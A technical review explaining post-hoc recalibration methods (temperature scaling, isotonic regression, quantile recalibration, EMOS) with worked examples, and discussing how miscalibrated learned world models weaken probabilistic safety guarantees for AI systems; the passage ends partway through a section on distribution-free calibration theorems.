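# Post-hoc recalibration of predictive distributions and the safety guarantees computed from them

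## Predictive distributions, calibration and guarantees relative to a model

Post-hoc recalibration corrects a trained model's probabilities without changing the model. A second, much simpler function takes those probabilities as input and returns adjusted ones. Its designer chooses this function by comparing predictions with outcomes in a calibration set held out of training. Common methods are temperature scaling, isotonic regression, quantile recalibration and ensemble model output statistics.

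The idea comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. Those forecasts were a little low, though with 15 cases the gap could easily be due to chance. Many machine-learning models are instead overconfident, giving probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

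Recalibration is relevant to AI safety because researchers in one research programme hope to prove upper limits on the probability that an AI system causes harm. The probabilities in such a proof come from a model of the world. Developers will often have to learn that model from data, and learned models are often miscalibrated.

### Predictive distributions and calibration

A single probability is enough to forecast whether it will rain, but for a quantity such as temperature, a model has to spread probability over all possible values. The result is called a predictive distribution. It is usually written as a cumulative distribution function F, where F(y) is the probability that the outcome is at most y.

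Suppose the forecast for noon tomorrow is a normal distribution with mean 4.5 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and let F be its cumulative distribution function. The forecast's probability integral transform (PIT) is F(Y), the predicted cumulative probability at the temperature Y that occurs. If the thermometer reads 6.5 °C, the PIT is F(6.5) = 0.84. One PIT value is weak evidence of calibration, but over many days a perfect forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5. Overconfident forecasts produce too many PIT values near 0 and 1, because outcomes fall in the tails of the predicted distributions too often.

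*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives current definitions. A forecast has probabilistic calibration if its PIT values are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. (For discrete outcomes, the forecast's distribution function F has jumps, and the definition places the PIT value at random within the jump.) Prediction intervals then have the right coverage on average. For example, the range between the 5% and 95% points of the forecast contains the outcome 90% of the time. Auto-calibration is a stronger condition. It requires that, across all the occasions on which the model issued a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution, so that P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y.

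Auto-calibration implies probabilistic calibration, but the converse fails. Gneiting and Resin (2021) show this in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* with a forecaster who issues three distributions equally often, for an outcome that can be low, middle or high.

| Forecast | Stated probabilities (low, middle, high) | Actual frequencies (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 |
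| B | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| C | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 |

On days with forecast A, the high outcome has a stated probability of 25% but happens 40% of the time. The PIT values are still uniform because the errors cancel across forecasts. For example, the share of PIT values below 0.25 is 0.25 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.40 for C, which averages to 0.25.

A probabilistically calibrated predictive distribution can still give event probabilities that are wrong on average. This cannot happen when a model directly forecasts a yes-or-no event such as a collision, because probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration coincide for binary outcomes. It can happen when someone computes a collision probability from a predictive distribution for distance. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives an example in which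 each day's outcome is normal with variance 1 around a mean μ, and μ varies from day to day as a standard normal variable. The "unfocused" forecaster knows μ but mixes the correct distribution, half and half, with a copy shifted by 1 up or down at random. The PIT values are uniform, yet the outcome exceeds 4 on about 0.23% of days, while the forecast probabilities of exceeding 4 average about 0.55%. The error is on the cautious side here, but it is more than a factor of two and does not show up in a PIT histogram.

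For this reason Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, define calibration for a chosen range of outcomes, from a to b. Outcome-conditional calibration requires that outcomes fall in the range as often as the forecasts predict on average, and that, among the outcomes in the range, the rescaled value (F(Y) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)) is uniformly distributed. Auto-calibration implies outcome-conditional calibration, but probabilistic calibration generally does not.

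### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

Even an auto-calibrated forecast can be nearly useless. Suppose 10% of a machine's runs start with a worn part, 10% of those runs fail, and no other runs fail. The overall failure rate is then 1%. A model that forecasts a 1% chance of failure for every run is auto-calibrated, because it issues only one forecast and 1% of the runs with that forecast fail. But the operator can't use the forecast to identify which runs are dangerous.

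Forecasters call such a constant prediction climatological. In the setting with the varying mean μ, it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and Gneiting and Resin describe it as ideal relative to no information. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts each from the climatological forecaster, the ideal one, the unfocused one and a fourth whose every forecast was wrong. All four PIT histograms were essentially flat.

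The climatological and ideal forecasters differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated their predictive distributions are. The ideal forecaster's distributions have variance 1, and the climatological forecaster's have variance 2. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a very sharp forecaster can still be very wrong. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing sharpness subject to calibration.

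Proper scoring rules measure both at once. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome, and it is proper if nobody can lower their expected penalty by reporting something other than the true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the main ones:

- The Brier score, for a yes-or-no event, is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.
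- The logarithmic score is −log p(y), the negative logarithm of the probability or density that the forecast gave to what happened.
- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", added up over all thresholds x.

For the machine, the constant 1% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.0099. A forecast of 10% for runs with a worn part and 0% for the rest scores 0.0090. Gneiting and Resin split an average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination (the ability to tell cases apart), plus the uncertainty inherent in the outcome. Neither forecast has any miscalibration, so the difference of 0.0009 is entirely due to discrimination. The difference is tiny because failures are rare, even though an operator would care a great deal about telling these runs apart. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can also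 rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

### Conformal prediction and total variation distance

Conformal prediction, a related technique, outputs a set of values that contains the outcome with a guaranteed probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the simplest version, which fits any model on half of the data, then computes the absolute error of each prediction on the other half and sorts the errors. With 99 errors and a target coverage of 90%, the 90th smallest error is the margin added on both sides of each new prediction. The resulting interval contains the new outcome with probability at least 90% however bad the model is, though a bad model yields wide intervals.

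The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines in the standard way, as the joint distribution of the data staying the same under any reordering. If the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Ziegel (2026), in *Calibration of probabilistic predictions*, extends this reasoning from intervals to whole distributions and obtains a band of distribution functions that contains a calibrated one.

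The guarantee is for average coverage. For the machine above, always issuing the prediction set "no failure" gives 99% coverage but misses every failure. Exchangeability can also easily fail, for example when conditions after deployment differ from those under which engineers collected the calibration set.

The total variation distance between two distributions, which can measure how far a model is from the truth, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For a run with a worn part, the constant forecast gives failure a probability of 1% and the true probability is 10%, so the distance is 0.09. If a model is within distance δ of the truth, each of its event probabilities is off by at most δ. This bound is much more reassuring for common events than for rare ones, because a model at a distance of 0.01 can assign zero probability to a disaster whose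 true probability is 1%.

### How a safety guarantee depends on its model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that safety-critical AI systems should carry a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This certificate may be a proof that no violation can occur or a verified upper bound on the probability of one.

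In a toy example, a warehouse robot is either clear of people or near one. The world model is a transition model, which gives the distribution of the next state from the current state and action. From "clear", the robot moves to "near" with probability 0.02 per step. From "near", it collides with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns to "clear". The specification allows a collision probability of at most 2% over 100 steps, starting from "clear". To collide at a given step, the robot must have been clear two steps earlier and near one step earlier, so the probability of a collision at that step is at most 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. A collision can occur at 99 of the 100 steps, so the total probability is at most 0.0198. This is within the 2% limit, so the verifier issues its certificate.

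If the real collision probability near a person is 0.03, the proof still contains no mistake, but the robot's actual chance of a collision within 100 steps is about 5.7%. In the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, the verifier's only inputs are the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the world model, not the real world. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness* describe all model-based verification as "only as good as the model of the system".

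A safety guarantee therefore depends heavily on where its world model comes from. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no world model, and level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which developers can test against models from the scientific literature. Level 3 adds a full audit by human experts, and level 4 requires formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification covers all possible worlds. A neural network trained to predict the next state, the sort of model that people recalibrate, is only at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are prone to being confidently wrong in novel situations. They suggest using Bayesian inference to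 get a distribution over many candidate models, and having the verifier take the spread into account.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They argue that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. In their simplest illustration, if a model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof over n steps gives real-world confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Their definition also allows the world model to return a set of distributions for each state and action, and they want it to overstate possible effects where feasible. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply, but the guarantee then depends on ε, which somebody has to estimate. A bound also needs errors that fall on the safe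 side. Ordinary recalibration does not supply that margin, because it returns one adjusted distribution whose errors balance out on average.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for world models that are predictive and can be analyzed formally.

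### Coherence and rare harm

Recalibration would enter this scheme between the learned model and the verifier, and two questions decide whether it helps there.

Recalibration may leave a model incoherent. A model is coherent if all its stated probabilities follow from one joint probability distribution. The robot's transition model is coherent, and its step probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 imply a probability of 0.0002 for a collision at step two. If an engineer recalibrates the two-step forecasts separately and the correction raises that figure to 0.0005, no single model produces all three numbers, and it is unclear what the verifier should analyze.

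The correction may not hold for harm events, the outcomes that the specification forbids. These are usually rare in the calibration set or missing from it, so the fit depends almost entirely on ordinary outcomes. Uniform PIT values do not establish that the tail probabilities are correct, as the example of the unfocused forecaster showed.

Several kinds of evidence bear on both questions. Theorems and calculations establish what follows from stated assumptions, such as exchangeability. Benchmark experiments measure how the corrections perform on held-out data, including data that differ from the calibration set. Archives of real forecasts, such as those of weather services, contain extreme outcomes that no experimenter planned. Experiments in which a system acts on its model's probabilities come closest to the intended use, because the system's actions affect which situations it meets.

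## How the four recalibration methods work

Each method applies a map to the model's predictions, and both the model's coherence and the probability of a rare event after correction depend on that map. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression correct the probabilities of classes, such as "collision" and "no collision". Quantile recalibration and ensemble model output statistics correct distributions over a quantity, such as a distance or a temperature. The simplest map has a single fitted number, and the most complex is a curve with as many steps as the calibration set has cases.

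### Temperature scaling

A neural network that chooses among several classes first computes a real number for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

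For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the results are:

| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 1 (no change) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| T very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A temperature above 1 makes a forecast less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so the top prediction and the model's accuracy stay the same.

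An engineer who has only the probabilities can still apply the method by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this gives the same answer. With two classes, setting T = 2 takes the square root of the odds. A collision probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and the square root is about 1 to 10, so the corrected probability is about 9%. A probability of exactly 0 stays at 0 for every T.

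*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) chooses the temperature T by minimizing the average logarithmic score, or log loss, on held-out data while keeping the network's parameters fixed. Suppose a two-class model gives its top class a probability of 90% in each of 100 calibration cases, and the top class is correct in 75 of them. At T = 1 the average log loss is 0.65. The loss is lowest when the corrected probability is 75%, which means odds of 3 to 1. The original odds are 9 to 1, and 3 is the square root of 9, so the best temperature is 2. This lowers the average loss to 0.56.

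This fit helps even though training usually minimizes the same loss. A network that already classifies almost all its training data correctly can still reduce its training loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1, which can increase its loss on new data. Guo and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the test data got worse. Overfitting may not fully explain overconfidence, and Mattei and Loureiro cite theoretical work that suggests a more complicated picture. Whatever the cause, fitting one parameter on fresh data leaves little room to overfit.

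Mattei and Loureiro trace the formula to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958, long before it was applied to neural networks, to test whether probabilities for yes-or-no events were calibrated. Cox estimated the inverse temperature β = 1/T and asked whether it could plausibly equal 1. An estimate below 1 means the probabilities vary too much, which machine-learning researchers now call overconfidence. Medical researchers still use versions of this test.

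In 1999 John Platt fitted a logistic curve with a slope and an offset to the scores of support vector machines, classifiers whose raw outputs are not probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, points out that for two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with the offset set to zero. Guo and colleagues proposed this one-parameter method for recalibrating neural networks and knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. Scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, now includes it, and the guide still calls it the simplest and most effective post-hoc method.

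Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss is a convex function of β, so a standard optimizer can find the best value without getting stuck in a worse local minimum. At that value, the average loss on the calibration set equals the average entropy of the corrected forecasts, which is the log loss expected if outcomes follow those forecasts. In the example with 100 cases, the original forecasts have an entropy of 0.33 but an actual loss of 0.65. At T = 2, both are 0.56.

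If the model makes at least one error on the calibration set, and its logits carry some information about the outcome, there is exactly one best temperature. If it makes no errors, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit gives the top class a probability of 1 in every case. This would be right for a model that never errs, but Mattei and Loureiro consider it more likely that the calibration set is too small. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of making no errors in 20 cases. Temperature scaling would then raise its calibrated 90% forecasts to 100%.

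One remedy is to require β ≤ 1, so that the correction can never make the model more confident. Another is to smooth the fit slightly, which in effect allows for errors that have not occurred yet. Developers of a safety-critical system should probably use one of these, since a good system may well make no errors on a modest calibration set.

**Why this formula.** Suppose an engineer wants a less confident version of one prediction and has decided how much entropy it should have. Many distributions have that entropy. Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling selects the one closest to the original prediction p, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence:

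KL(q, p) = Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k) = −H(q) − Σ q_k log p_k

Here H(q) is the entropy of the new distribution q. With H(q) fixed, minimizing the divergence means maximizing Σ q_k log p_k. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier for the entropy gives log q_k = β log p_k + constant, which is temperature scaling. In the paper's example, the prediction (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) has an entropy of 0.36. The nearest distribution with an entropy of 0.9 is about (0.12, 0.26, 0.62), which corresponds to a temperature of about 2.7.

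The theorem assumes that one class is the most probable and that no class has probability zero. Versions of it date to at least 1978. The theorem is a good argument for the form of the correction, but a weaker one for using the same T for every input, because a single temperature produces different entropies for different inputs.

A higher temperature always increases the entropy of each prediction, but Mattei and Loureiro warn that it can also change the overall class proportions in unexpected ways. If a model correctly gives collisions a probability of 1% in every case, and errors on other classes lead to a temperature of 2, the predicted collision rate will rise well above the true one. This can happen because fitting the temperature does not force a class's average predicted probability to match its frequency.

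Matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration use richer formulas than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which Guo and colleagues also introduced, replaces the vector of logits z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and vector b are fitted. Dirichlet calibration applies the same kind of formula to the logarithms of the probabilities. Both methods can correct the average probability of each class, but they can also change which class has the highest probability. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction in either family that never changes the top class.

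The proof starts with the case where all logits are zero, so all classes tie. They must still tie after the correction, so all entries of b are equal. Comparing other ties shows that W must be a positive multiple β of the identity matrix plus a matrix whose rows are all the same. That second matrix and b each add the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output, so only β has any effect.

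Getting more flexibility without changing the top prediction therefore requires a nonlinear correction, such as a second network that computes a separate temperature for each input. These results apply to single predictions. Language models usually apply a temperature at each step, which does not in general give the same distribution as applying it to the whole sequence.

### Isotonic regression

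Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher original forecast should never get a lower corrected one, so it is useful when a simple formula fits badly. Silva Filho and colleagues show that a logistic curve applied directly to probabilities suits an underconfident classifier but fits an overconfident one poorly. The curve can also miscalibrate a classifier that was already calibrated, because no choice of its parameters leaves all probabilities unchanged.

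Guo and colleagues credit Zadrozny and Elkan (2002) with the use of isotonic regression for calibration. The method chooses a nondecreasing function f that minimizes

Σ (f(p_i) − y_i)²

where p_i is the original forecast for case i and y_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Divided by the number of cases, this sum is the Brier score of the corrected forecasts. The usual way to find f is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which dates from the 1950s:

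1. Sort the cases by their original forecasts. Put each case in its own block, with its label y_i as the value of the block.
2. Look for two neighboring blocks where the left value is higher than the right one. Merge them, and give the merged block the average of all its labels.
3. Repeat step 2 until the values never decrease from left to right.

Suppose six cases, sorted from lowest to highest forecast, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Only the third and fourth are in the wrong order. Merging them gives both their average label, 0.5, and the values then never decrease as the forecast rises.

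| Original forecast | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected forecast | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Sometimes one merger creates another violation. With the labels 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, merging the third and fourth cases gives 0.5, which is below the second case's value of 1. The algorithm then merges the second, third and fourth cases, and each gets a corrected forecast of 2/3.

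Each corrected value is the frequency of the event within its block, so the corrected forecasts are auto-calibrated on the calibration set. This may not hold for new data. In the example, the method turns a forecast of 10% into 0% and a forecast of 90% into 100%, each based on two cases. In general, every forecast below the lowest one at which the event occurred gets a corrected probability of exactly 0. If the calibration set contains no harm events, the corrected probability of harm is 0 for every forecast.

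Merging also discards information, because the two cases originally forecast at 0.4 and 0.6 now have the same corrected forecast. This is no loss if their ordering was only noise, but six cases are too few to tell.

Guo and colleagues describe isotonic regression as a generalization of histogram binning, which divides the forecasts into fixed intervals and replaces each forecast with the event frequency in its interval. Isotonic regression chooses the intervals and the values together. Silva Filho and colleagues also call it the ROC convex hull method, because its blocks correspond to the straight segments of the convex hull of the ROC curve. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every decision threshold.

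The method doesn't extend easily to more than two classes because it relies on ranking cases from less to more likely. The common workaround is to fit a separate map for each class against all the others. The corrected probabilities then usually don't sum to 1, so an engineer has to divide each by their sum. If the maps return 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the sum is 1.2, and dividing by it gives 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. Silva Filho and colleagues caution that the probabilities may no longer be calibrated after this step.

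Separate maps can also change the top prediction. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured a test error of 27.83% before and after temperature scaling, and 28.41% after isotonic regression. On movie reviews with five sentiment classes, isotonic regression instead reduced the error from 49.5% to 48.55%.

### Quantile recalibration

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, extended the idea of Platt scaling from classes to quantities. Their map acts on cumulative probabilities. Let F be the model's distribution function for one case and Y the outcome, so that F(Y) is the PIT. For each level u between 0 and 1, define

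R(u) = P(F(Y) ≤ u)

The corrected distribution function is G(y) = R(F(y)).

The forecast for noon tomorrow, with a mean of 4.5 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, has a 90% quantile of 7.1 °C, so the model gives a 90% chance of a temperature no higher than that. If only 80 of the readings on 100 past days were at or below the 90% quantile forecast for that day, then R(0.9) = 0.8. The corrected forecast gives an 80% chance of at most 7.1 °C, and the probability of a warmer noon rises from 10% to 20%. If 90 of the 100 readings were at or below the 97% quantile forecast for that day, then R(0.97) = 0.9, and the corrected 90% quantile for tomorrow is the original 97% quantile, 8.3 °C.

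The true map R makes any model probabilistically calibrated, and the proof takes one line. Write Z = F(Y) for the original PIT, and assume that R is continuous and strictly increasing, so that it has an inverse. The PIT of the corrected model is G(Y) = R(Z), and for every level u

P(R(Z) ≤ u) = P(Z ≤ R⁻¹(u)) = R(R⁻¹(u)) = u.

The first step applies the inverse of R to both sides of the inequality, and the second uses the definition of R as the distribution function of Z. The corrected PIT values are therefore uniform, however bad F was. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) gives essentially this proof.

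In practice R is unknown, and the engineer estimates it from the calibration set:

1. Compute the PIT value Z_i of each case.
2. For each Z_i, compute the fraction of all the PIT values that are no larger than Z_i.
3. Fit a nondecreasing function to these pairs of numbers.

Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression for the last step. Because the fractions already rise with Z_i, there are no out-of-order points to merge. Utpala and Rai (2020) point out in *Quantile Regularization* that the fitted curve therefore passes through every point and reproduces the empirical distribution of the PIT values. They regard this as a tendency to overfit, and they also object that the corrected distribution function is not smooth and that its density has jumps.

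Dheur and Ben Taieb compare the empirical step function with two alternatives. One connects the points with straight lines, and the other replaces each step with a smooth S-shaped curve. They also show that quantile recalibration is a special case of conformal prediction, which gives it a guarantee for finite calibration sets.

These versions can differ greatly in the tails. Suppose the largest of the 100 PIT values is 0.998, which for tomorrow's forecast corresponds to 10.3 °C. The original model gives a 0.009% chance of more than 12 °C. The step function equals 1 above the largest PIT value, so it reduces this chance to 0. The linear version puts a probability of 1/101 above the largest PIT value, where the original model put 0.002. It therefore multiplies every probability beyond 10.3 °C by about five, which raises the chance of more than 12 °C to 0.044%. In both versions, the calibration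 case with the largest PIT value alone determines the correction above 10.3 °C.

Kuleshov and colleagues advise fitting the map on a separate calibration set, or splitting the training data into parts and rotating which part serves for calibration. But in their own experiments they fitted it on the training set and reported no significant overfitting. Fitting on the training set is risky for a large network, because its errors there may be much smaller than its errors on new data, and the map would then leave the network overconfident.

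A consistent bias also shows up in the PIT values, so quantile recalibration can move the center of a forecast as well as its spread. If only 40% of outcomes fall below the stated median, recalibration raises the median. Kuleshov and colleagues note that corrected medians get worse only if there are too few calibration data or conditions change. The forecasts usually become less sharp when the original model was overconfident.

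Both methods can use isotonic regression, but they target different kinds of calibration. For a yes-or-no event, isotonic regression estimates how often the event happens when the model issues a particular forecast, so it targets auto-calibration. Quantile recalibration pools the PIT values from all forecasts, so it targets only probabilistic calibration. The "unfocused" forecaster's PIT values are already uniform, so R(u) = u and quantile recalibration would leave its wrong tail probabilities unchanged.

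### Ensemble model output statistics

Weather services run their numerical models several times with slightly different starting conditions. The resulting set of forecasts is an ensemble, and a wide spread among its members suggests an uncertain forecast. Most ensembles are biased and too narrow. If the outcome behaved like one more member of a five-member ensemble, it would be equally likely to take any of six ranks, four of which lie within the ensemble's range, so the range would contain it two-thirds of the time. For surface temperatures in the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000, the range of one such ensemble contained only 28.7% of the outcomes.

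In 2005 Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed a correction known as EMOS. It builds on model output statistics, a regression technique that forecasters had long used to correct single-valued forecasts. In its simplest form, EMOS replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution:

mean = a + b × (ensemble mean)
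variance = c + d × (ensemble variance)

The coefficients a and b correct the bias, and c and d correct the spread. Suppose the five members forecast 3, 4, 4.5, 5 and 6 °C for noon tomorrow. Their mean is 4.5 and their variance (dividing by five) is 1. With a = 0.5, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 1, the EMOS forecast is a normal distribution with mean 5 °C and variance 4 (standard deviation 2 °C).

This form suits ensembles whose members are interchangeable. The original version gives each member its own weight, because Gneiting and colleagues studied an ensemble whose members used data from different weather centers and differed in skill. Using only the ensemble mean there made the scores up to 7% worse. But when members produce very similar forecasts, some of the separate weights come out negative, which would mean that a higher forecast from one member lowers the prediction. Gneiting and colleagues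 therefore also offer a variant that allows no negative weights, and it performed equally well.

**Fitting by minimum CRPS.** The fit chooses the coefficients with the lowest average CRPS on recent data. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS has an exact formula:

CRPS = σ { z [2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π }, with z = (y − μ)/σ

Here Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. If the thermometer reads 7 °C tomorrow, the EMOS forecast has a CRPS of 1.20, while a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean of 4.5 and variance of 1 has a CRPS of 1.94. If it reads 4.5 °C, the narrower ensemble forecast does better, with a CRPS of 0.23 against 0.52 for EMOS. EMOS uses the coefficients that minimize the average CRPS over many days.

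This fit may not reach the best solution, unlike the fit for temperature scaling. Gneiting and colleagues use a standard numerical optimizer and warn that its result can depend on the starting values. They refit the coefficients for each forecast on the 40 most recent days with data. In their tests, forecasts improved sharply as the training period grew to 30 days and slowly got worse beyond 45 days, presumably because the weather models' biases change with the seasons.

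The fitted coefficients also show whether the ensemble's spread is informative. For sea-level pressure on 25 May 2000, the fit gave c = 5.74 and d = 0.00, so the forecast variance did not depend on the ensemble variance. Over the preceding training period, the correlation between ensemble variance and squared error was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 over the whole half-year.

Gneiting and colleagues chose the CRPS over the traditional log loss because it is less sensitive to outliers. As an outcome moves away from the forecast mean, the CRPS grows in proportion to the distance, but the log loss of a normal distribution grows with its square. A few large misses can therefore make forecasts fitted by log loss too wide. For temperature, prediction intervals with a nominal coverage of 66.7% covered 72.7% of outcomes when fitted by log loss and 68.6% when fitted by CRPS. Lower sensitivity to outliers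 is an advantage for ordinary forecasting, but less clearly one for a safety bound, since the large misses that the CRPS gives less weight to may be the most relevant data.

**Other distributions.** A normal distribution suits temperature and pressure, but not wind speed, which can't be negative and has a long upper tail. Baran, Szokol and Szabó (2020), in *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model for calibration*, describe several alternatives that forecasters fit in much the same way, by minimizing the CRPS or the log loss:

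- The truncated normal version, from 2010, cuts off a normal distribution at zero and rescales the rest. The ensemble determines its location and scale.
- The log-normal version, from 2015, has a heavier upper tail, so it gives more probability to very strong winds. Its mean and variance are linear functions of the ensemble forecasts and the ensemble variance.
- The generalized extreme value version, from 2013, uses the distribution function G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)). The location μ depends on the ensemble members and the scale σ on the ensemble mean. The shape ξ does not depend on the ensemble. A positive ξ gives a heavy upper tail, while a negative ξ sets a maximum wind speed and gives anything above it a probability of zero.

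The extreme value version worked well for high wind speeds in earlier studies, but it gives some probability to negative speeds. Baran and colleagues fix this by truncating the distribution at zero, which replaces G(x) with (G(x) − G(0)) / (1 − G(0)).

The choice of distribution strongly affects the estimated probability of extremes. For a forecast with a mean wind speed of about 8 m/s and a standard deviation of about 3 m/s, the truncated normal distribution gives a 0.003% chance of wind above 20 m/s, while the log-normal gives 0.34%, about a hundred times more. Most calibration sets contain too few such winds to show which is right, so the estimate depends largely on which distribution the forecaster assumes.

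EMOS also treats each place and quantity separately. Gneiting and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reproduce how weather at neighboring places varies together.

### What each map can and cannot change

Once fitted, each of the four maps uses only the model's own output. Two cases with the same original forecast, or the same ensemble, get the same corrected forecast, so recalibration cannot make a constant forecast more informative.

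The maps differ in what they preserve and in how they treat outcomes more extreme than those in the calibration set.

| Method | What it can change | What it cannot change | What determines extreme probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | How confident each forecast is | The order of the classes; probabilities of exactly 0 | The same T as for all other probabilities |
| Isotonic regression (two classes) | The probability for each level of the original forecast, including to exactly 0 or 1 | The order of two forecasts, though it can make them equal | The event frequency in the lowest or highest block |
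| Quantile recalibration | The center, spread and shape of each distribution | Which outcomes the model considers impossible, except by adding to them; PIT values that are already uniform | The most extreme PIT values and the way the map extends beyond them |
| EMOS | The mean and variance of each forecast | The chosen family of distributions | The tail of that family |

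## Theorems on what recalibration guarantees

The proof that quantile recalibration works uses the true map R, but an engineer must estimate R from n pairs of predictions and outcomes. Even the simplest correction, replacing every forecast with the event's overall frequency, has this problem. Using the true frequency would give perfect calibration, but a calibration set yields only an estimate of it.

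Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, study approximate calibration for yes-or-no events. A corrected forecast is (ε, α)-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − α, it lies within ε of the true event frequency among cases with the same corrected forecast. For example, with ε = 0.02 and α = 0.1, the forecast has at least a 90% chance of being within 2 percentage points of the true frequency. A forecast of 5% is within that margin if the true frequency is between 3% and 7%.

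Such a guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every original model and every data distribution. It still requires the calibration cases and the new case to be independent draws from the same distribution.

### Scaling has no distribution-free guarantee, but binning does

A recalibration method is injective if it never gives two different forecasts the same corrected value. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling are injective. Gupta and colleagues prove that no injective method has a distribution-free guarantee whose error ε shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows.

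Most models output a continuous range of probabilities, so almost every case has its own forecast. Suppose a calibration set contains 1,000 different forecasts, and the event happened in about half of the cases. The event might have a probability of 50% at every forecast, or it might be certain at some forecasts and impossible at others, in a completely irregular pattern. With one outcome per forecast, the data look the same either way. Correcting every forecast to about 50% would be right in the first situation and wrong by about 0.5 in the second. For α = 0.1, the theorem's proof implies that ε must be at least 0.2, however large the calibration set is.

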